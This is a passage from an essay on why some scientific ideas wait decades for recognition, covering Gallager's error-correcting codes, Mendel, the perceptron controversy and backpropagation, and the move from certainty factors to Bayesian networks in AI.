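*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* describes a likely example of such a change. In 1994 two researchers at a Japanese telephone company published a theoretical paper on flat, honeycomb-shaped sheets of silicon atoms. The paper received little attention for almost 15 years, until scientists working on graphene, the same structure made of carbon, took an interest. Other physicists had isolated graphene only in 2004.

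Robert Gallager's low-density parity-check codes are a better-documented case. Noise on a radio link or telephone line flips some of the bits in a message, and an error-correcting code adds redundant bits so the receiver can correct the errors. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that almost error-free communication is possible at any rate up to a definite limit, but his proof did not supply a code that a real receiver could decode. Gallager proposed one in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT and published it as a paper in 1962 and a book in 1963.

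The sender chooses the redundant bits so that certain groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. The receiver starts with a probability for each bit, based on the noisy signal, and then works out what the rest of each group implies about it. If p_i is the probability that the i-th other bit in a group is a 1, the group implies that the remaining bit is a 1 with probability

$$P = \frac{1 - \prod_i (1 - 2p_i)}{2}$$

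Suppose a group has two other bits, one with a 90 percent chance of being a 1 and the other with a 10 percent chance. Then P is 82 percent. If a second, independent group also gives 82 percent, the two together give about 95 percent. The receiver repeats these calculations, feeding each round's results into the next, until every group has an even number of 1s or it gives up.

"Low-density" means that each group contains only a few of the bits. Groups must be small because uncertainty accumulates within them. If a group contained ten other bits, each known with 90 percent confidence, they would give only 55 percent confidence in the value of the remaining bit.

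Gallager's codes work best on blocks of thousands of bits, with many rounds of calculation for each block. Computers of the early 1960s could barely simulate this, and nobody could build it into a receiver at a reasonable price. Engineers used codes that took less computation to decode. By the 1990s chips had become fast enough, and in 1993 Claude Berrou and two colleagues came close to Shannon's limit with turbo codes, a different design that also decodes in repeated rounds. David MacKay and Radford Neal then rediscovered Gallager's codes and showed that they perform about as well. Wi-Fi, satellite television and 5G phones now use Gallager's codes.

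Hardware probably does not account for the whole delay. Michael Tanner published a generalization of the codes in 1981, and it also got little attention, even though chips had improved enormously by then. Turbo codes changed expectations by showing that repeated decoding works in practice, which theorists had been unable to prove.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker generalizes from cases like this, arguing that an idea in computing can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that had to wait for suitable hardware is neural networks. An older example is the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but could not build, partly because its components were so hard to make precisely.

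Hooker also warns that progress in hardware can work against an idea. Chip makers now design processors for the operations that today's neural networks use most, chiefly multiplying large matrices. Capsule networks, an alternative design that relies on other operations, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on these specialized ones. As chips become more specialized, unusual ideas fall further behind, and hardware that suits them may become less likely to arrive.

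Defenders of any failed method can also use the hardware lottery as an excuse, saying that the right machine has not arrived. Gallager had a stronger case because he had shown that the work per bit in each round does not grow with block length. An engineer in 1963 could therefore have estimated how fast and how cheap a chip would need to be.

### Mendel as a hard case

Writers have used Mendel to illustrate nearly all of these causes. Stent considered him premature because nothing in the anatomy or physiology of 1865 corresponded to separate units of heredity, and biologists were not used to statistics. By 1900 they had watched chromosomes divide, and statistics had become common in biology. Barber counted Mendel among the victims of resistance, citing the botanist Carl von Nägeli, who was far more prominent than Mendel, corresponded with him and was unimpressed. Others blame the obscurity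 of the journal or of Mendel himself, an explanation that Stent rejected.

Some historians deny that Mendel's paper was much neglected. Mueller Wille (2018) describes a long and passionate dispute in which one side sees the 34 years of silence as a tragic oversight and the other sees them as an illusion created by reading later genetics back into the paper. Mir and Ausloos report that, as early as 1970, Eugene Garfield challenged the claim that nobody had recognized the paper's importance. On the skeptical reading, Mendel described experiments on plant hybrids, and the few people interested in hybrids read his paper that way. The botanists who revived it in 1900 were competing for priority and had reasons to present it as the origin of a new science.

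The traditional story still has defenders. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg accepted it in a 2004 letter, *Resistance to scientific discovery*, which also mentioned his extensive debates with Stent about Avery. But if the skeptics are right, a botanist who read Mendel in 1870 and saw only a careful study of peas did not make much of a mistake. Mendel is poor evidence about why recognition comes late, but the claim that important work sometimes waits decades for recognition does not depend on him, since the cases of Romans and Gallager support it.

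### Judging prematurity in the present

Avery's and Mendel's discoveries look premature in hindsight, but Stent insisted that his criterion also works in the present, and he gave two examples from his own time. One was a report by some psychologists in the 1960s that they could transfer a memory by training an animal and injecting an extract of its tissue into an untrained one. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the experiments, and few neurophysiologists tried, although a positive result would have been enormously important. Stent thought they were right not to try, because nobody could explain how the brain would store experience in such molecules or read it back. The finding would therefore have been premature "whether true or false".

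His other example was extrasensory perception (ESP). As a young scientist, he heard two biologists argue about whether to test for it with better experiments. He later decided the tests would have been pointless, because without some hypothesis about how ESP might work, no one could tell whether a positive result had another explanation.

So scientists can recognize prematurity at the time, at least roughly. They may disagree about which steps are simple, and a step that is simple for a microbiologist may not be for a geneticist. But knowing that a discovery is premature does not help much in judging whether it is right. Avery's discovery, which was right, meets the criterion, but so do memory transfer and extrasensory perception, neither of which has entered accepted knowledge in the half century since. Stent's historical examples all turned out well because he chose them from discoveries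 that had already done so. Calling a current idea "ahead of its time" amounts to predicting that it will be accepted, and nothing in the definition of prematurity supports that prediction.

A better indication is whether anyone can name the missing step. Avery named it when he wrote that, if the results held up, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity whose chemical basis was "as yet undetermined". That was a problem for chemists, and within a few years Chargaff had made progress on it. By contrast, nobody could say which discovery in physics or physiology would make sense of extrasensory perception.

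### What to do about each cause

Waiting makes sense when an idea is premature or lacks an enabling condition, but only if something outside the idea is changing. A defender who asks for more time should be able to say what is changing, who is working on it and how anyone would know that it had arrived. Even then, the idea may not need continuous funding. Gallager moved on to other problems, and his codes were still usable thirty years later. Paying people to work on a premature idea makes more sense if they are trying to supply the missing step themselves.

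An overlooked idea needs a better exposition, written for the people who could use it and published where they will see it. Waiting does little to help, since each year's new papers make the idea harder to find. Writing the exposition usually takes little work compared with further research, and it helps explain the neglect. If the intended users read a clear account and still have no use for the idea, its defenders can no longer blame obscurity.

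The remedy for resistance to an idea is a test, preferably one that skeptics can run themselves. Lederberg said his early work had this advantage, since other laboratories could easily repeat it and did. He thought that resistance was indispensable to science and that being ignored was worse than being disputed. Polanyi's experience suggests that good evidence may not be enough while a theoretical objection stands, so the defender also has to answer the objection or notice when someone else has. Hook similarly advises people with unorthodox claims to connect them to what the field already accepts and, if others cannot reproduce the result, to find out why.

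## Neural networks after the 1969 critique

Neural networks are a standard example of a wrong early verdict in AI. In 1969, two eminent scientists proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable connections could not compute a very simple function. Two of the three leading American groups had already quit by then, and neither had found a way to train more than one layer. In the usual story, the proof applies to neural networks in general, funding disappears, and the field loses decades before it turns out to be right.

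### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a hypothetical nervous system that learns to sort images. A grid of sensory units, the retina, registers the image. Each association unit receives signals from a random selection of these sensory units and fires if their total reaches a threshold. A response unit then computes a weighted sum of the association units' signals, which determines the system's answer. In the simplest version, learning changes only these weights.

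At first Rosenblatt strengthened whichever association units were active. His later rule, now the standard one, changes the weights only after a mistake. If x_i is the signal from unit i, w_i its weight, θ the threshold, y the machine's answer (1 or 0) and d the right answer, the rule is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (d-y)\,x_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - (d-y)$$

If the machine should have fired and did not, the rule raises the weights of the active inputs and lowers the threshold. If it fired wrongly, the rule does the reverse. For example, a machine with two inputs can learn "and", which means firing only when both are 1. If its weights and threshold start at zero and it cycles through the inputs (1,1), (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), it makes ten mistakes and then no more, ending with weights of 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gets every example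 right, the rule will find one after finitely many corrections.

The publicity claimed much more than this. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings without human training. At a press demonstration that year, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials, but it had not learned what a square is. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the machine judged similarity by how much two images overlapped on the retina, so it could not match a square on the left with one on the right. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and in 1962 he listed fifteen open problems with perceptrons.

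### What Minsky and Papert proved

Exclusive-or is the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit computes it by firing when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The unit must not fire at (0,0), so θ ≥ 0. It must fire at (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires at (1,1), where it should not. Therefore no choice of weights and threshold computes exclusive-or, and the learning rule never stops adjusting them.

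This proof applies to a unit connected directly to the inputs. A full perceptron can compute the function by including one association unit that fires only when both inputs are 1. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) therefore asked how much of the retina each association unit needs to cover. Without a limit on coverage the question is trivial, since one association unit could compute the whole answer. They called the largest number of points that any association unit depends on the perceptron's order.

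Their result on parity generalizes exclusive-or. The task is to say whether the number of black points is odd. Rearranging the points does not change the answer, so a working perceptron will still work if its weights are averaged over all rearrangements. The response unit's total then depends only on the number of black points, m, and in a perceptron of order k it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For parity, the total has to switch sides of the threshold each time m increases by 1, from 0 up to the full number of points, n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n, which means that some association unit has to depend on the entire retina.

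The other famous result concerns connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses figures made of three long parallel bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the top, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected. Moving either link to the bottom connects the figure, but moving both leaves the top bar loose. If each association unit covers only a small patch, no unit covers both ends. To classify the figures correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold when either link moves. Moving both links adds the two increases together, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or proof again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

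Limiting the number of points each association unit can depend on, instead of the size of its patch, does not help much. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, any perceptron that detects connectedness needs units that each depend on many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also thought Rosenblatt's convergence theorem was less impressive than it sounded, because a machine with finitely many settings could find a correct one by trying them all. The speed of learning matters more, and they showed that for some geometric tasks learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. The book also contains positive results, such as that a perceptron can test whether a figure is convex by checking only three points at a time.

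### The "sterile" remark

All these theorems are correct. The statement that aged badly comes near the end of the book and concerns perceptrons with more than one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert saw "no reason to suppose" that the attractive features of the simple perceptron would carry over to them. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem.

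They did give some grounds for the judgment. In a fuller version of the passage on the quotation site Quotewise, they observe that a machine without loops, and with a limit on order at each layer, still has finite order. That is true, but it is a weaker obstacle than it may appear, because if each unit has at most ten inputs, three layers can combine information from 1,000 points, and each further layer multiplies that by ten. They also warned that without such a limit the theory becomes too general to be informative. Neither point shows that a multilayer machine would fail to learn anything useful.

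O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was certainly a bad guess, but his announcement quotes it only from "Our intuitive judgment" onward, leaving out the invitation to prove it wrong.

### From theorem to general verdict

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that as symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, was becoming established, this led people to read these proofs as showing that neural networks had no future. Much of the evidence is in his earlier thesis, which is based partly on interviews with the participants.

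By the time the book appeared, few people were left in the field to answer it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years trying to train networks with several adjustable layers but, as Widrow told Olazaran, "never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive antennas and filters. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same problem, and its money was running out. In 1966 it began work on Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic AI, after hiring one of Minsky's students to teach the group the programming language LISP.

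Rosenblatt carried on. He was building a perceptron named Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak, but he could not get the large grants he wanted. An official at the Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, put its grants at $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI. (ARPA money also helped pay for the critique, as Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, acknowledge.)

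Some of the pressure came from changes in American science funding that had nothing to do with neural networks. Funding growth slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague later called Rosenblatt a victim of the amendment. Rosenblatt had also spent time on detecting distant planets and on memory transfer in rats, the line of research that Stent considered premature. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

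Rosenblatt's collaborator David Block published a reply in 1970. He wrote that perceptron researchers regarded the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design. He added that people cannot see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, so failing at parity counts little against a model of perception. But his case for multilayer networks was mostly a prediction that they would prove interesting once the mathematics improved.

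Minsky and Papert had not been neutral. Papert admitted in 1988 that part of their drive came from seeing money and energy "dissipated" on misleading attempts to apply networks. He also complained that the field had appropriated their work as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". Minsky had sounded prouder in 1981, when he said that the book put a stop to papers on perceptrons. Retelling blurred the result further. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reports that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute "x OR y", which it can do easily. (Weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 are enough.)

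Olazaran shows that the theorems did not imply the general verdict. He also argues that technical superiority never explains how a scientific controversy ends, because the controversy decides which side counts as superior. His own interviews make that hard to accept in full. Widrow and the SRI researchers were enthusiasts with working machines, and they left in large part because of a technical problem they could not solve, a reason that did not depend on anyone misreading the 1969 critique.

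A few researchers kept working on neural networks. Stephen Grossberg did so throughout the 1970s, and in Japan Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a multilayer network for recognizing characters. The learning rule that Widrow had developed with Marcian Hoff for single-layer networks became a commercial success in modems and echo cancellers for telephone lines, where engineers called it adaptive filtering.

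### Hidden layers and backpropagation

A network needs only one extra unit between its inputs and output, called a hidden unit, to compute exclusive-or. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weights of 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it fires only at (1,1). Both inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −2. A single active input sends 1 to the output, which fires. Two active inputs send 2, but the hidden unit subtracts 2, so the output does not fire.

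The limits of single-layer networks were already known in 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with exclusive-or and observed that a network with enough layers can compute any logical function. The difficulty was training multilayer networks, because the perceptron rule provides no way to determine which hidden unit caused an error at the output. Threshold units make this harder, because a slight change to one weight usually leaves the output unchanged, with no indication of whether the change was in the right direction.

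Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Unit j adds up its weighted inputs to get x_j and produces an output y_j that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right answers. Because everything is smooth, calculus gives the effect of each weight on E, starting at the output and working backward:

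$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}\, y_j(1-y_j), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji}, \qquad \Delta w_{ji} = -\varepsilon\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, y_i$$

The first equation converts the error at a unit's output into an error at its input. The second calculates the error for a hidden unit i by adding up the errors of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight w_ji. The third changes each weight by a small step, set by ε, in the direction that reduces E, and one backward pass does this for the whole network.

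In one test, a network with six inputs and just two hidden units learned to detect whether a pattern of 0s and 1s was symmetrical about its middle. This took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In another test, a network learned family relationships from 100 examples and then correctly completed the four that the researchers had held back. Its hidden units had come to represent useful features, such as a person's generation, that nobody had programmed in.

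Rumelhart and colleagues cited *Perceptrons* for a proof that detecting symmetry requires hidden units, and they did not refute Minsky and Papert's theorems. They also did not supply the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought someone might find. Backpropagation can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbors but not the best, and Rumelhart's group could report only that, in their experience, this rarely did much harm.

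The mathematics of backpropagation predates the paper. Papernotes' *Backprop* credits Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos with deriving it in the 1970s. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis was about how rounding errors accumulate in computer programs. Werbos presented his version in a 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioral sciences. Neither thesis reached the people who had been stuck on the problem, most of whom had stopped looking for a solution by then.

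### The second decline and ImageNet

Backpropagation made neural networks popular again for less than a decade. By the mid-1990s many researchers preferred other methods, particularly support vector machines, which separate two classes by solving a problem with a single best solution, so training cannot get stuck in a worse one. Networks with many layers were also hard to train because the factor y(1−y) in the first equation above is never more than a quarter. Over ten layers, ten such factors shrink the error signal to less than a millionth of its size unless large weights compensate, so the early layers barely learn.

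By the late 1990s, Yann LeCun's convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, were reading a substantial share of American bank checks. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio continued their research on neural networks, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported their work from 2004.

The second decline ended, by most accounts, with the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to label photographs using 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep convolutional network. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. (The winning figure comes from averaging several networks, but a single one got about 18 percent in validation tests, still far ahead.)

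Three developments since 1986 made the network possible. The first was ImageNet, which supplied about 1.2 million labeled training images. Its creators had gathered the images from the internet and paid online workers to label them. The second was graphics cards made for video games. Krizhevsky used two of them to train the network, with its 60 million adjustable parameters, in five or six days, a clear instance of Hooker's hardware lottery. The third was a set of improvements to training, including units whose output rises in a straight line with a slope of 1 once they are active. With that slope, the error signal no longer shrinks by a factor of four or more at each layer.

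A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* doubts that money could have brought these conditions sooner, arguing that special circuit boards for perceptrons and backpropagation were possible but would have been unavoidably expensive. This is surely right for networks the size of the 2012 winner. Much smaller networks would have been feasible earlier, since those in the 1986 paper had only a few dozen units.

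### The length of the delay

The neural network delay lasted anywhere from 12 to 54 years, depending on which events one counts from and to:

| Start | Years to the backpropagation paper (1986) | Years to ImageNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's first perceptron paper (1958) | 28 | 54 |
| SRI gives up neural networks (1966) | 20 | 46 |
| *Perceptrons* (1969) | 17 | 43 |
| Werbos's thesis (1974) | 12 | 38 |
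| Backpropagation paper (1986) | – | 26 |

The longest figure overstates the neglect, because it includes the years around 1960 and 1990, when perceptrons were fashionable. They were out of favor for roughly 35 years, in two stretches of similar length. The natural figure for judging the "sterile" remark is 17 years, the time from the verdict to a widely noticed demonstration that it was wrong. The 43-year figure suits readers who care only about when the technology began to beat its rivals on a major public test.

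The delay could also be measured from *Perceptrons* to the first appearance of the missing method, which Linnainmaa had a year later. By that measure, discovery was hardly delayed, and nearly all of the 17 years passed between his work and the point when neural network researchers rediscovered the method and showed what it could do.

### Was it the same idea?

Minsky and Papert analyzed a machine with a single adjustable layer on top of fixed, local association units, which differs from the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Their machine still cannot compute parity or connectedness, so critics were right about "the perceptron" if the term means that machine.

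The multilayer extension, which Minsky and Papert had dismissed in a few sentences, eventually succeeded. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen had all wanted to build it. Rosenblatt's 1962 book describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure", though it kept the threshold units and relied partly on chance to decide which earlier connections to change. The supporters had the right goal but lacked the smooth units and the calculus that made it achievable. Later researchers also had to add convolution and a great deal of data before the networks could beat other methods at recognizing photographs. The case supports the claim that experts in AI have dismissed ideas that later succeeded, although Minsky and Papert had labeled their mistaken judgment as a guess.

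A supporter of neural networks in 1975 could have pointed to some real evidence. Everyone who had studied the matter knew that networks with hidden layers could compute what a single layer could not, so no impossibility proof ruled them out. Both sides agreed on exactly what was missing, a rule for training hidden units. Widrow had reported in 1962 that a trial-and-error method worked on a very small two-layer network. The single-layer rule was in practical use in telephone equipment, and computers were getting cheaper every year.

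However, three capable groups had looked for the missing learning rule for years and failed. Their partial successes led to nothing larger, and faster computers alone would not have supplied the rule. Nobody in 1975 could have said when it would be found, or even estimated the rate of progress. A supporter who had come across Werbos's thesis would have had a much stronger case, but it is not clear that any had.

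On that evidence it was reasonable to keep a few mathematicians on the training problem and to search neighboring fields for a solution, which would have cost very little, but not to build the large machine Rosenblatt wanted. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, thought such a machine would be pointless, and he was probably right without a way to train its hidden layers.

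## Probability in AI before and after Bayesian networks

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published an essay on how a machine could represent its knowledge in formal logic. They agreed that such a system would eventually have to express how likely events are, but objected to attaching a numerical probability to every statement. They argued that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the probabilities. A formalism that required such numbers would therefore be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning that nobody could use it in practice to express the facts they have. They also saw no clear way to assign probabilities to statements about "all" or "some" things that would match how strongly people believe them.

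AI researchers also had a computational objection. In the most general case, a program that reasons about several uncertain facts needs their joint distribution, a table of the probability of every combination. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Someone has to supply all but one of these probabilities; the last follows because they must add up to 1. To find the chance of a disease in a patient with three known symptoms, a program working directly from the table would have to go through 131,072 entries. Each additional variable doubles the table.

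### A trial in Leeds

A well-known shortcut was to assume that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known. A program then needs only the probability of each disease and of each symptom given each disease. For one yes-or-no disease and 19 yes-or-no symptoms, that comes to 39 numbers. Critics called the method "idiot's Bayes" because the independence assumption is often false. The method also usually assumed that the patient had exactly one of the listed diseases.

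During 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues tried a program of this kind at one hospital in Leeds, on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. The program used what a mid-ranking doctor had recorded on first seeing each patient. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one, which usually came from an operation, in 279 cases (91.8 percent). The most senior doctor on each case was right in 242 (79.6 percent), despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients whose pain had no identifiable cause, and the senior doctors did so in 27.

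The trial covered one surgical unit and a complaint with only seven common diagnoses, so it did not show that the method would work for medicine in general. But it did show that the probabilities could be obtained by counting, because the program took them from the records of earlier patients. When the Leeds group replaced them with doctors' own estimates in a later study, the program did markedly worse. McCarthy and Hayes were therefore partly right to doubt that people could supply the probabilities from their own judgment.

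Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the approach at eight centers with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from about 46 to 65 percent. The study compared periods before and after the system arrived, and some of the gain may have come from the forms on which doctors now had to record symptoms.

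### Certainty factors

Most AI researchers of the 1970s preferred programs built from rules that an expert could read. The best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed to identify the bacteria causing blood infections and meningitis and to recommend antibiotics. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) reports that the medical experts kept using words such as "suggests", so the rules needed a measure of uncertainty. The team tried probability first and then replaced it with a scheme of its own.

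Each rule had a certainty factor (CF) between −1 and 1, which represented how much the evidence should change one's belief in the conclusion. Two favorable pieces of evidence for the same conclusion combined as

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2 - CF_1\,CF_2$$

and the factors along a chain of rules were multiplied. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of a Mr. Holmes, whose two neighbors phone to report that his burglar alarm is ringing. If the calls support "alarm" with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, together they give 0.95. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" with a factor of 0.99 then gives 0.94 for a burglary.

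Certainty factors give the wrong result when Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes it more likely that the alarm rang, so the rule from "alarm" to "burglary" makes a burglary seem more likely too. Holmes should think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against a burglary does not help, since it would lower his belief in a burglary even if nobody had phoned about an alarm. Certainty factors also count three news reports as three pieces of evidence when all of them come from one source.

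Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that the scheme had not escaped probability at all. One can translate a positive certainty factor into a likelihood ratio λ, which measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

$$CF = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to ratios of 2 and 10. For independent pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply to give 20, and 1 − 1/20 is 0.95, exactly what the combining formula gives. But the translation works only if the evidence is independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, and if the rules form a tree. These conditions are even stronger than the assumption people had criticized in idiot's Bayes, and they are almost impossible to satisfy with more than two possible diseases.

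The MYCIN team knew about many of these problems early. In January 1976, Edward Shortliffe, who had designed the scheme with Bruce Buchanan, described several of them in an internal memo and outlined five alternatives. J. Barclay Adams made several of the same points later that year in a formal critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976). The team implemented none of Shortliffe's alternatives, mainly because the program was already performing very well.

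A 1979 experiment by William Clancey and Gregory Cooper helps explain why. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules to coarser and coarser scales. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment never changed. When the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, nine of the ten cases got a different list of suspected organisms, but seven still got the same treatment. One drug often covers many organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about which organisms were present and still recommend a good treatment. The result also weakens the 1969 objection, because rough numbers might have been good enough for probabilities too.

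### Pearl's networks

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, found a way to keep probability without the enormous table or the assumption that all symptoms are independent. In a Bayesian network, as Pearl, in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, defined it in 1986, each variable is a point in a diagram and arrows run to it from the variables that influence it directly, known as its parents. The arrows may not form a cycle. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, its more distant ancestors provide no further information about it. The joint distribution is then a product of small pieces:

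$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i\big)$$

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. If each of 20 variables has at most three parents, 160 numbers are therefore enough, in place of 1,048,575. (The true maximum is 143, because without cycles at least one variable has no parents, and a few others cannot have all three.)

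Holmes's problem needs three variables. Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1 percent chance on a given night, independently of each other. The alarm rings with probability 0.9 if there is a burglary, whether or not there is also an earthquake. It rings with probability 0.5 if there is only an earthquake, and otherwise never. The network takes six numbers and the full table takes seven, so the saving is trivial at this size. When Holmes learns that the alarm is ringing, the probability of a burglary becomes

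$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.009}{0.01395} \approx 0.65$$

If the radio then reports an earthquake, the factor of 0.01 for the earthquake drops out of the second term in the denominator, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.009/0.504, or about 2 percent. If Holmes hears the report without knowing about the alarm, the probability stays at 1 percent. The certainty-factor rules could not produce both results.

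Bayesian networks also rely on judgments that experts are better able to make. Doctors can say what directly affects what before they think about any numbers. Heckerman notes that they also find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom indicates the disease. MYCIN's rules required the second kind of estimate, but a network can use the first kind in calculating how probable the disease is given the symptom.

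*Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a real network about the size of the example, for newborn babies with heart defects referred to the Great Ormond Street hospital in London. It has 20 variables, many with more than two possible values. A full table would have about a billion entries, but the experts had to supply only 230 numbers. In the network, a report of thickening in the heart's left ventricle raises the probability of one defect from 22 to 64 percent. The researchers intended the network mainly as a demonstration, partly because hospitals did not yet have the computers to use it routinely.

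### Exact inference and its limits

Calculations can still be slow even with fewer numbers. In Pearl's first methods, from the early 1980s, each variable exchanged short messages with its neighbors until all the probabilities reflected the evidence. This gives exact answers when at most one route connects any two variables, but many real networks have more. If a disease affects both the lungs and the heart, and both affect blood oxygen levels, then evidence can travel by two routes and a simple exchange of messages counts it twice.

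Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an exact method for general networks in 1988. It links any two parents of the same variable, ignores the direction of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The diagram then divides into overlapping clusters in which every variable is linked to every other, and these clusters can always be arranged as a tree. Neighboring clusters exchange tables for the variables they share. After one sweep toward the middle of the tree and one back out, every cluster has the correct probabilities.

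The work grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. In an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, where each pixel depends only on the one above it and the one to its left, at most four numbers per pixel, or 40,000 in all, define the whole distribution. But however one adds the links, some cluster will contain more than 100 pixels, and its table will have more than 2^100 entries. Cooper, who had tested MYCIN's sensitivity in 1979, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for every network would also solve many other problems considered intractable. For difficult networks, programs use random sampling or other approximations, which often work well but have no general guarantee of accuracy.

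The critics of the 1970s were therefore right that probabilistic reasoning is infeasible in general, but they wrongly assumed that the problems people care about are as hard as the general case.

### How quickly opinion moved

Cheeseman argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that all the new schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". He thought the usual objections to probability came from defining it as a frequency. Under that definition, the probability of an infection given a particular set of symptoms depends on earlier patients with exactly those symptoms, and there may be none. If probability is instead a measure of belief given the evidence, one can calculate it from whatever is known, using an assumption such as independence to fill the gaps. One can then revise the assumption if its predictions fail.

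Cheeseman also answered the complaint that a single number conceals ignorance. Someone who knows that a die is fair should give a six a probability of 1/6, and so should someone who knows that it is loaded but not which way. The two differ in how much they expect to change their minds after seeing some throws, and probability theory can represent that difference. He was less convincing on the objection about computation, because filling in the gaps in a large problem can take far too much work. Pearl's networks answered that objection better.

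The defenders of probability had some reason to feel like outsiders. In a review for *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, Simon Parsons recalls that a group who felt they were not getting a fair hearing started a conference on uncertainty in AI in 1985, and that their claims for probability met a "somewhat frosty reception". ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers from that first meeting, including work by Pearl and Heckerman. A year later, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986) reintroduced a proof that a few intuitive requirements on degrees of belief lead to the laws of probability. The physicist Richard Cox had published the proof in 1946, but they found that it had "remained obscure", which makes it a small case of delayed recognition too.

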